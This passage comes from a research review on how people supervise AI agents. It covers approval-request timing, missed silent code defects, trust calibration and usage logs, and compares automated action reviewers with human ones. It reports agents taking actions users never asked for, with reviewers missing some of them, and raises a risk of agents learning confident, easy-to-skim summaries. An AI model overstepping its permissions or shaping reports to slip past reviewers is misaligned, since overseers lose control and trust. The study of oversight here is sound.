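4. **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from that point.

A late check can make the last stage very slow. In one of the researchers' test tasks, filling a shopping cart, the agent took eight steps and got each one right 87.5% of the time, so its chance of finishing without an error was only 34% (0.875⁸). If it made a mistake in the second step, a user who checked at the end would have to wait for seven steps to run again.

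The researchers' model weighs that risk against the time each check takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If all steps take equally long, the expected time from there to a correct result is

C + P·V(j) + Σ qₘ[D(m − i) + K + R(j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over every step m at which the first error could occur, from i + 1 to j. C is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step since the last check was right. For each m, qₘ is the chance that the first error is there. The user then spends D on inspecting each step up to the error and K on correcting it, and waits R for each step that the agent redoes. V is the lowest expected time for the rest of the task from a given point.

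The software works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the value of j that minimises this time at each point. It asks for checks more often when errors are likely or slow to repair, and less often when checking takes a long time. It can also use a different error rate for each step and update these rates as the user confirms or corrects the agent's work.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, a saving of 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The checks helped mainly when the agent went wrong early, saving about 29% of the time, compared with about 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When it went wrong late, they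 added 4.5% to the time.

Every trial in this comparison contained an error, so checks had more chance to help than they would with a dependable agent. Participants also did not try approving every step, so the result shows only that a few checks can be quicker than one at the end. The model measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo anything it gets wrong, which is true of a shopping cart before payment but not of an email already sent. The researchers leave money, other risks and compulsory checks before high-stakes actions to future work.

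### Which confirmations help

The evidence favours asking for a few confirmations, before costly or irreversible steps, and describing the consequences of each step. The evidence is strongest for the advice on wording. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved far fewer harmful requests when they could see the details, the original instruction and the earlier steps. It is uncertain whether summarising the consequence adds much to those facts. Yan found that people approved much of the overreach even after reading a clear description of it, so plain wording alone isn't enough. Telling users that they had not asked for the action might make requests work better, but none of these experiments tested that change separately.

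The advice to ask before irreversible steps is mostly inference. Zhou and colleagues showed that well-timed checks can save time, but none of the experiments measured whether a check just before an irreversible step prevents more harm than one elsewhere. The reasoning is still strong, because a later check can't recover what the user has already lost. With the earlier figures for Friday's flight (a 5% error rate, a 60% chance of catching an error and a $400 loss), a check just before payment prevents about $12 of loss on an average rebooking. A check on each flight search prevents almost none, because the traveller can search again. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, also considered whether they could undo an action when deciding whether to permit it.

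An undo button doesn't always make an action safe to automate. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides actions into four groups: those that software can reverse exactly, those it can only compensate for, those that are difficult to recover from and those that nobody can reverse. If the refund agent pays the wrong customer, for example, the shop can ask for the money back, but the customer may refuse. To restore something, the agent needs a record of its earlier state, permission to change it back and a tested method. It must also avoid destroying later work.

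Keeping requests few has the least direct support. In Yan's experiment, the design with the most requests blocked the most overreach, but participants answered only 18 requests, whereas some users of coding agents face hundreds in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that routine requests use up attention that a reviewer needs for dangerous ones, so an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks less often. People may also find ways to avoid the requests. Auto-approve settings contributed to 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, and 13 of the 16 people in Li, Khabra and colleagues' study had used "always allow" just to get rid of requests. Fatigue is therefore a serious concern, but none of these experiments varied only the number of requests, so they cannot show how many is too many.

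For Friday's flight, the traveller could let the assistant search freely and have it ask once before paying. The request should show the route, date, total price and cancellation terms next to the original instruction. The assistant should ask again before it writes to the hotel. Even when they had to approve each action, Yan's participants let through two in five overreach actions, so the traveller should not rely on refusing bad requests. A spending cap would still limit the damage if the traveller pressed "allow" without reading.

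## Experiments on noticing mistakes and deciding when to rely on an agent

Approval requests arrive while an agent is still working. When it finishes, the user has to judge whether the result is right and, before the next task, whether to use the agent at all. Several experiments have tested how well people make these two judgements.

### Finding mistakes in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that two of its six programs were correct, two had a silent defect (the code was wrong but passed the automatic tests supplied with the task), and two failed those tests, with a comment explaining why. Participants could not finish a task until the tests passed, but they knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

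In one task, the code had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the silent defect made it ignore refunds. Anyone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). Most of those who missed a defect had made some effort to check the code:

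| How far participants got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did any check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the remaining two defects without following this path. The biggest drop came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases, participants misread evidence of the defect on their screens.

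In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect survived, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.1 when they missed a defect and 4.3 when they fixed one, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

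Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. People who often delegate work to agents may therefore become quicker at delegating without becoming better at checking. But some checks require knowledge of the task more than of code. For example, a shop owner who can't program still knows that a charge and an equal refund should cancel out.

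People caught between 8% and 75% of defects, depending on the task, so 39% is not a general estimate of how well people check agents' work. Still, it suggests that the 60% catch rate in the earlier flight example could be optimistic. With a 39% catch rate, the expected cost of errors on Friday's flight would rise from about $8 to about $12, which is still less than the $25 that delegating saves. On the $5,000 trip, it would rise from about $100 to about $153.

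### What a visible failure changes

Participants readily noticed the failures that the tests exposed. Dissanayake and colleagues found that, overall, seeing one failure did not make people more careful with the next task. Participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

The timing may have mattered, though. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. This is consistent with a single success making people relax, but the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive.

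Learning how their own solutions had done may have had a more lasting effect on participants. They got this feedback after three tasks, then fixed 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. They checked no more often, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they interpreted the evidence better. Everyone received the feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice. Average confidence hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09.

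### Showing people what the agent did

If people don't know where to look for a mistake, a better record of the agent's work might help. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

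In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed. The estimate was in the record, but many participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

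The researchers then tried three shorter summaries. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process".

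For the last study, the researchers built a display around the list of requirements. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants used this display for half of their tasks and the ordinary record for the other half. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

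| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row follow from the study's published averages. They show that participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy rose slightly because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

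With so few people, the other differences are uncertain too. The 95% interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Even so, the rise is worrying, because someone who is confident in a wrong answer has less reason to check it again.

### Why seeing more can mislead

A piece of evidence should make someone more confident only if it is more likely to appear when the work is right than when it is wrong. Suppose an agent books the correct flight 80% of the time. It writes a tidy, sensible account of its steps after 95% of correct bookings and 90% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, reading such an account should raise the traveller's confidence from 80% to only 81%:

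(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81

Now suppose the traveller compares the airline's confirmation with the original request. They find a match for 99% of correct bookings and, because they sometimes overlook a discrepancy, for 10% of wrong ones. A match should raise their confidence that the booking is correct to about 98%. The one-page confirmation is much stronger evidence than the agent's account, even if that account runs to twenty pages.

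A reader impressed by the amount of evidence can easily get this backwards. The display in the last study made that mistake easier because the researchers based it on the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, participants saw a green tick next to that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

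People also tend to check what is easy to check. Participants often verified the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots, and missed a mistake elsewhere. Correct sums are reassuring, but the agent may still have used the wrong prices. A record of the pages an agent visited also can't show what was on the pages it never opened. One participant said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

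### Following the agent's eyes

Watching an agent work can narrow people's attention. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Examples are a pre-ticked consent box and an optional account that looks compulsory.

Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on another eight by watching recordings they could pause or skip. Each task contained one of 16 dark patterns. Participants avoided ten of the patterns more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. For example, 80% avoided a harmful default setting when supervising, but only 33% did when working alone.

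But participants were not necessarily better at spotting manipulation when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. That difference is small, but the interviews also suggest that people noticed less when supervising. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected, or only at the tab it had open. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones."

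Much of the improvement probably had other causes. Participants often ended a task because the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation. Operator was also fairly resistant by itself, avoiding 11 of the 16 patterns in the researchers' earlier test without supervisors. It stopped to ask a person about the other five, but supervised participants avoided those five least often, at rates from 25% to 82%, and asking a person is a weak safeguard if the person can't see what is wrong either.

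Each page contained only one trick and all the personal details were fictional, so the exact rates may not carry over to real shopping. The narrowing of attention is a more general concern. After watching an agent choose the 7:40 flight, the traveller may check it carefully and never learn that there was a cheaper one at 8:15.

### Deciding when to let an agent answer

The experiments so far gave people an agent and tested whether they noticed its mistakes. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether people knew when to use one. In its quiz tournament, 23 experienced players formed teams, and each team chose two of 16 AI agents per round. Over 24 matches, the researchers recorded 387 decisions about whether to let an agent act alone and 1,440 about whether to adopt its answer.

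In one part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues got easier as it went on, and any player or agent could interrupt with an answer. A wrong answer lost the team points and shut it out of that question. Teams could prevent an agent's wrong answers by muting it, but they had to decide before hearing the question or the agent's answer. The traveller faces a similar choice between letting an assistant rebook flights alone and doing it personally.

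Muting an agent helped eight of the nine teams, which the researchers estimate gained 79% of the points they would have gained with perfect foresight. But teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points. In another 18% of cases they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average, and so lost its help for much of the round.

In the other part, each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw an answer, an explanation and a confidence score from each of its two agents. It then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right about 43% of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right about 59% of the time. The teams' final answers were right about 82% of the time, compared with about 78% if they had always picked the better of their two agents' answers.

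In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams still failed to use a correct AI answer in 3.7% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.5%. When one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of failing to use a correct AI answer was much higher, at 60.7%. An agent that agrees with a team may have made the same mistake, even though its agreement feels like independent confirmation.

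The overall error rates are much lower than in the coding study, probably because a good quiz player can often recognise a correct answer that they couldn't recall. A traveller judging whether a fare is refundable has no such advantage. The players were also experts who soon learned whether each answer was right, and the questions targeted known weaknesses of people and AI, which gave each more chances to correct the other. Teams did better than people or AI alone, but this may not hold for non-experts who rarely find out when they were wrong.

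### Carrying trust from one task to another

An agent that is good at one task may be bad at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested whether people judge an AI separately on each task. Their 240 participants did ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let an AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

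The AI was a script that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. For every ten points higher that participants rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next, before seeing it do any of the new task. So if the traveller's estimate of the assistant rises from 60% to 95% because it sorts mail well, their initial estimate for its flight bookings might be 10 to 15 points higher.

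The researchers treat any carry-over of trust between tasks as a departure from rationality. That standard is too strict for real products, where doing well at one task can be some evidence of ability at another. A traveller who has never seen an agent book a flight may reasonably expect more from one that handles email well than from one that garbles it. It would be a mistake, though, to give that evidence more weight than a few actual bookings.

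People were also slow to correct their impressions. The researchers compared them with a standard Bayesian model, in which each new result should change a belief by

(result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

The result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of results seen so far. The number n measures how firmly the person held their first belief, counted in imaginary earlier cases. If someone starts at 60% with n = 10 and the AI's first answer is wrong, their estimate should fall by 60 ÷ 11, or about 5.5 points. Participants typically changed their estimates by about half as much as they should have under the model. The researchers had calculated n from what participants said they would believe after a right or wrong answer, so people underreacted even by their own standards.

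People were more likely to delegate when they believed the AI performed better, with odds roughly 17% to 20% higher for a belief ten points higher. Among people with equal faith in the AI, those more confident in their own ability delegated less. Biswas and colleagues conclude that reliance on AI depends more on what people believe about its performance than on the performance itself. Measured accuracy mattered largely through its effect on those beliefs. Once the researchers accounted for what people believed about the AI's accuracy in one task, its actual accuracy in that task did not predict their starting estimate in the next.

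Slow updating might help explain why the quiz teams muted bad agents too late, although neither experiment tested that link. It could be a bigger problem in everyday use, because participants in this experiment saw the right answer after every round, while a traveller may never find out that the assistant missed a better flight.

This was the largest of the five experiments and did not depend on programming skill. But the AI was scripted and its accuracy never changed within a task, and each decision was a single choice between the AI's answer and the participant's own. Real delegation usually involves more steps and less feedback.

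### Aids that helped people judge

Visible failures helped because nobody had to go looking for them. A shop could similarly have its software stop any refund that exceeds the order's value. Such checks catch only the mistakes that somebody anticipated, and in the coding study, passing tests gave false reassurance about the rest. One participant said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

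Tests worked better when people designed them around a specific requirement. Another participant noticed that the task required the code to treat a word in capitals and the same word in small letters as identical, but the supplied example never tested this. When they tried it, the code failed. It is useful to ask what result would prove the work wrong, and a user who tells the agent to "check everything" leaves that question to the system that made the mistake.

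Pointing people to evidence has had mixed results. In the quiz, explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switches to an AI's answer. In the study of Magentic-UI, links to the agent's steps may have saved time but did not help people catch more wrong answers. The results may differ because quiz players could compare a cited clue with the question, whereas many of the links led back to the agent's own account. The quiz finding is only a correlation, and better agents may both cite more evidence and give better answers.

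Confidence scores did little to help quiz teams choose between agents. When teams relied on the scores to revise an answer, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 92% when they relied on their own knowledge. The scores were not comparable because each agent calculated its confidence differently. Teams learned more from watching the agents perform. They began with no information about the agents, but at the in-person tournament the agents they chose most eagerly also tended to score the most points.

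Nobody has yet shown that these aids work for ordinary users when mistakes would have serious consequences. The coding study recruited people who knew Python, and the Magentic-UI studies recruited technology workers who had used agents before. The stakes were low, and one programmer said they would have checked more carefully if the task had been serious. More careful checking would probably help, but in 23 of the roughly 43 failures in the coding study, people had already made extra checks of the wrong kind.

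## What usage records show about how people supervise agents

Most people in these experiments had little to lose and used an agent only briefly. Companies that sell agents keep records of people supervising agents on their own work, in some cases for months. These records show how much people rely on an agent, such as how often they let it act alone, stop it or correct it. But a company can rarely tell from them whether the finished work was good.

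Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the results because it sells agents that need less supervision. In February 2026 Anthropic reported on millions of interactions from two sources. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and link sessions by the same user. It could see only individual tool calls (such as a request to run a program or send a message) and their immediate context for agents that customers had built on its models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the transcripts, so a Claude model classified them.

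### From approving to interrupting

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

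Anthropic concludes that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

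*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, collected almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, contrary to Anthropic's finding, users interrupted more often (4.5% of turns) than the agent asked for clarification (about 3%). These developers were early adopters working on public projects, so they may differ from Anthropic's users, but the disagreement is a reason not to count on an agent to ask when it is unsure.

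Interruptions are also a small part of supervision. After about 46% of prompts, the developers' next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. They therefore objected about ten times as often after the agent had stopped as they did by interrupting it. Objecting afterwards works well for code, which a developer can change before anyone uses it, but a traveller who objects at the end of a turn may find that the agent has already written to the hotel.

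### How often a person is involved

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that other companies had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% figure probably overstates the human involvement visible in the data. When Anthropic checked its classifier by hand, the "no human involvement" labels were nearly always right, but some calls labelled as having human involvement had none. However, some customers' staff may have reviewed the work later, which Anthropic could not see. Involvement also fell as tasks got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

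The 0.8% is a share of actions, about 8,000 in the sample, not a share of tasks. If an agent makes 50 tool calls to rebook a flight and one of them sends a message to the hotel, only 2% of its actions are irreversible, but every rebooking includes one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and coding agents often make many small edits that are easily undone. An assistant that handles correspondence and payments could have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it suspects that many of the riskiest were tests.

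### What people decide, and what they need to know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions when people work with Claude Code. It covers about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

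Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. If the shop's owner asks for a program that adds up monthly refunds, whether to count store credit separately is a planning decision, and which programming language to use is an execution decision.

The model also rated how well each user seemed to know the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. The rating is specific to the task. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python counts as an expert if they can tell the agent which reconciliation rules a program must enforce and catch the case it mishandles at the end of the month. An experienced engineer using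 an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

Anthropic's strictest measure of success, "verified success", required the model to judge that the user had achieved their goal and to find firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request or the user's explicit confirmation. Many useful sessions leave no such evidence, so a 30% verified success rate does not mean the agent failed in 70% of sessions.

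| | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Gave up with no code written after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

These figures adjust for the type, value and subject of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software job. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so people could get most of the benefit without deep expertise.

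The user's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, but that may only be because they are more likely to tell the agent when they have what they wanted.

This may be because the agent already makes most of the choices that require programming knowledge but depends on the user to explain what the result must do. Someone who knows the subject can state the rules, recognise a wrong answer and redirect the agent after a failure. They can also delegate more at once. Each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice.

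The evidence for this explanation has weaknesses. The model rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a confused session could lower both ratings. People outside software who choose to use a coding agent are also probably more comfortable with technology than most of their colleagues. Work can also contain serious faults despite firm evidence of success, like the silent defects that the supplied tests missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment.

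People who know a subject well can still miss security weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner on developers' saved code and found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when the agent had written more than 99% of it, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways. Developers objected to the agent's work about equally often in both cases, so frequent corrections don't guarantee that someone is catching the mistakes that matter.

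Before delegating a task, a non-technical user can usefully ask whether they know enough about it to specify the result and recognise a wrong one. A shop owner can reasonably ask an agent for a refund calculator and compare its total with a month they have already added up. If the agent builds a page that stores customers' card details, the owner can see that it accepts a payment but not whether a thief could read the card numbers, so a specialist needs to check that.

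### Replacing the user's approval with automated review

Automated review is now a standard product feature. Anthropic introduced it partly because Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval requests. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97%. It sees such a high rate as a sign that many people click without reading.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users review requests carefully. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A careful user who refuses every harmful request and 2% of the harmless ones will approve about 97% overall. A careless user who refuses 3% of requests at random will also approve 97%, but will let through nearly all the harmful ones. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they read some requests. However, they may have rejected plans because they wanted something else rather than because the plans were dangerous.

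Automated reviewers approve most requests too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted workspace and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three, compared with the 720 times it would have asked without the reviewer.

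A reviewer should be judged by which actions it stops. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4%, or about 40. It also missed 17% of 52 real overreaching actions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of overreaching actions, but that test used artificial cases, so the two miss rates are not comparable.

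Anthropic later compared its automated reviewer with people. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a study. They knew it was about coding but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People stopped six commands that the reviewer allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

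The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might refuse more. The testers were also reviewing commands, whereas Yan's participants read plain-language requests about everyday errands and blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved each action.

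Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This difference is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

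Automated review is a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise approve everything or turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the checks off. Someone who understands each request and reads it carefully may lose protection by switching to automated review. Anthropic acknowledges this and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their automated review does not guarantee security.

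A user who can't read a command probably gains from having a model check it, but they can judge better than the model whether they wanted a message sent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default in most of its Claude apps for subscribers on several plans, although the test results it gave came from Claude Code. The shop should therefore still hold large refunds for a person to approve, however well the reviewer performed on code.

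### Whose supervision the records describe

The mix of people who use agents is changing quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex from OpenAI, reports that weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. An average taken in June therefore describes different people from one taken in January, and it can change even if nobody has changed how they work.

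People are also delegating more work at once. Each week, more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at the same time. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold between the start of the year and June. Someone running three agents can watch only one closely, so watching and interrupting is a less dependable form of oversight.

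Errands like the traveller's appear mainly in records of consumer agents. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with Perplexity's Comet browser and its assistant. Personal use made up 55% of the requests to the agent, professional use 30% and education 16%. Courses and shopping for goods together accounted for 22%. These figures show that many people delegate everyday tasks, but they don't measure how carefully people check the results.

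Findings about how people supervise coding agents may not apply to other tasks. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may hand over control more slowly or supervise differently.

### Whether experience makes people better supervisors

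If experienced users supervise better, organisations could let staff loosen their controls as they gain experience. Anthropic more cautiously interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring", and argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The same figures have several other possible explanations.

Part of the increase in interruptions may come from users turning on auto-approve. A user who approves each action can stop one by refusing permission, but with auto-approve on, they have to interrupt the agent. They could therefore interrupt more often while objecting to the same number of actions as before.

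Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching mistakes. In about 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 19%, users had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements.

The experienced users may also differ from newer users in who they are and what work they do. Anthropic's comparison covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and it published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start, and people who disliked working with the agent may have left long before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code's default at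 the time was to ask before each action, so some of the rise in auto-approve may come from users discovering the setting.

Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A rise or fall in interventions is not evidence of good supervision unless someone also knows how many mistakes there were to catch.

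*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over time as they repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. It covered 11,429 reviews, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code.

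Yu and colleagues considered whether reviewers had simply become more lenient or the work easier. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period, from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, and agents' submissions did not get smaller. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did. That leaves three possibilities:

- Reviewers had learned, correctly, that the agents deserved more trust.
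- A growing backlog pushed them towards approving.
- They had become used to approving and were checking less (habituation).

Yu and colleagues favour habituation, combined with a growing workload, as the explanation because comments declined as approvals rose. But comments would also decline if the agents had improved and reviewers read just as carefully, because reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. All the agents received updates during 2025, and the study has no direct measure of the quality of their code, as the researchers acknowledge. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time when nobody was looking at the code.

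Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that experience can make supervision worse. Their argument has three steps:

1. To supervise well, people need to pay attention, know what the agent is doing and understand the task.
2. Working with agents wears these down. Repeated requests cause fatigue, watching gives people less sense of what is happening than doing, and skills fade without practice.
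3. When a rare failure comes, the person is therefore less prepared to step in than before they used the agent.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying idea in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train their agents on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, that training could reward agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to skim. They raise this as a risk and have not observed it.

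One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent needs them to follow and authorise a series of actions. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adapt. These reasons suggest that adapting might be hard, but don't show that people couldn't do it. Feedback may have helped the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study to improve, so experience may be more useful when people find out what they missed, which everyday users often don't.

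Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older forms of automation and from chatbots, so it doesn't establish that months of supervising agents makes people worse supervisors. Their claim about fatigue has more direct support. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, and most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found supervision demanding even when agents reduced their workload. But fatigue during a session is different from the effect of months of experience. Anthropic's testers were also approving requests rather than watching and interrupting, so the experiment can't show whether experienced users' way of working catches more problems.

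Experienced people may put more of their effort into the start of a task. Schulz, writing for the coding company Cursor, describes Suproteem Sarkar's study of tens of thousands of its users, which found that experienced developers were more likely to plan before coding. "Experienced" here refers to software development, not to supervising agents. Schulz also explains that whether a user accepts an agent's code depends on how well it fits what they wanted and how demanding they are. A rising acceptance rate could therefore mean better code or lower standards.

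The usage records show that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users, but not whether they do it better. A fair test would compare the share of serious mistakes that each group catches on similar tasks, and none of these records provides that comparison.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs that reviewers' attention is slipping, such as spending less time on each review while approving as much as before, or no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are ambiguous, because people also review faster when an agent becomes easier to check. The shop can test attention better with the known cases it can use to measure its reviewers' accuracy, because missing a planted error is the reviewer's mistake however good the agent is.

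The shop could repeat that test each month and track what share of the planted errors the same employees catch. It would need about 100 planted errors in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, so a small shop may have to combine several months. If the share fell, the shop could rotate staff or give them breaks, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and lower the amount the agent may refund without approval.

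## What users and organisations say they need

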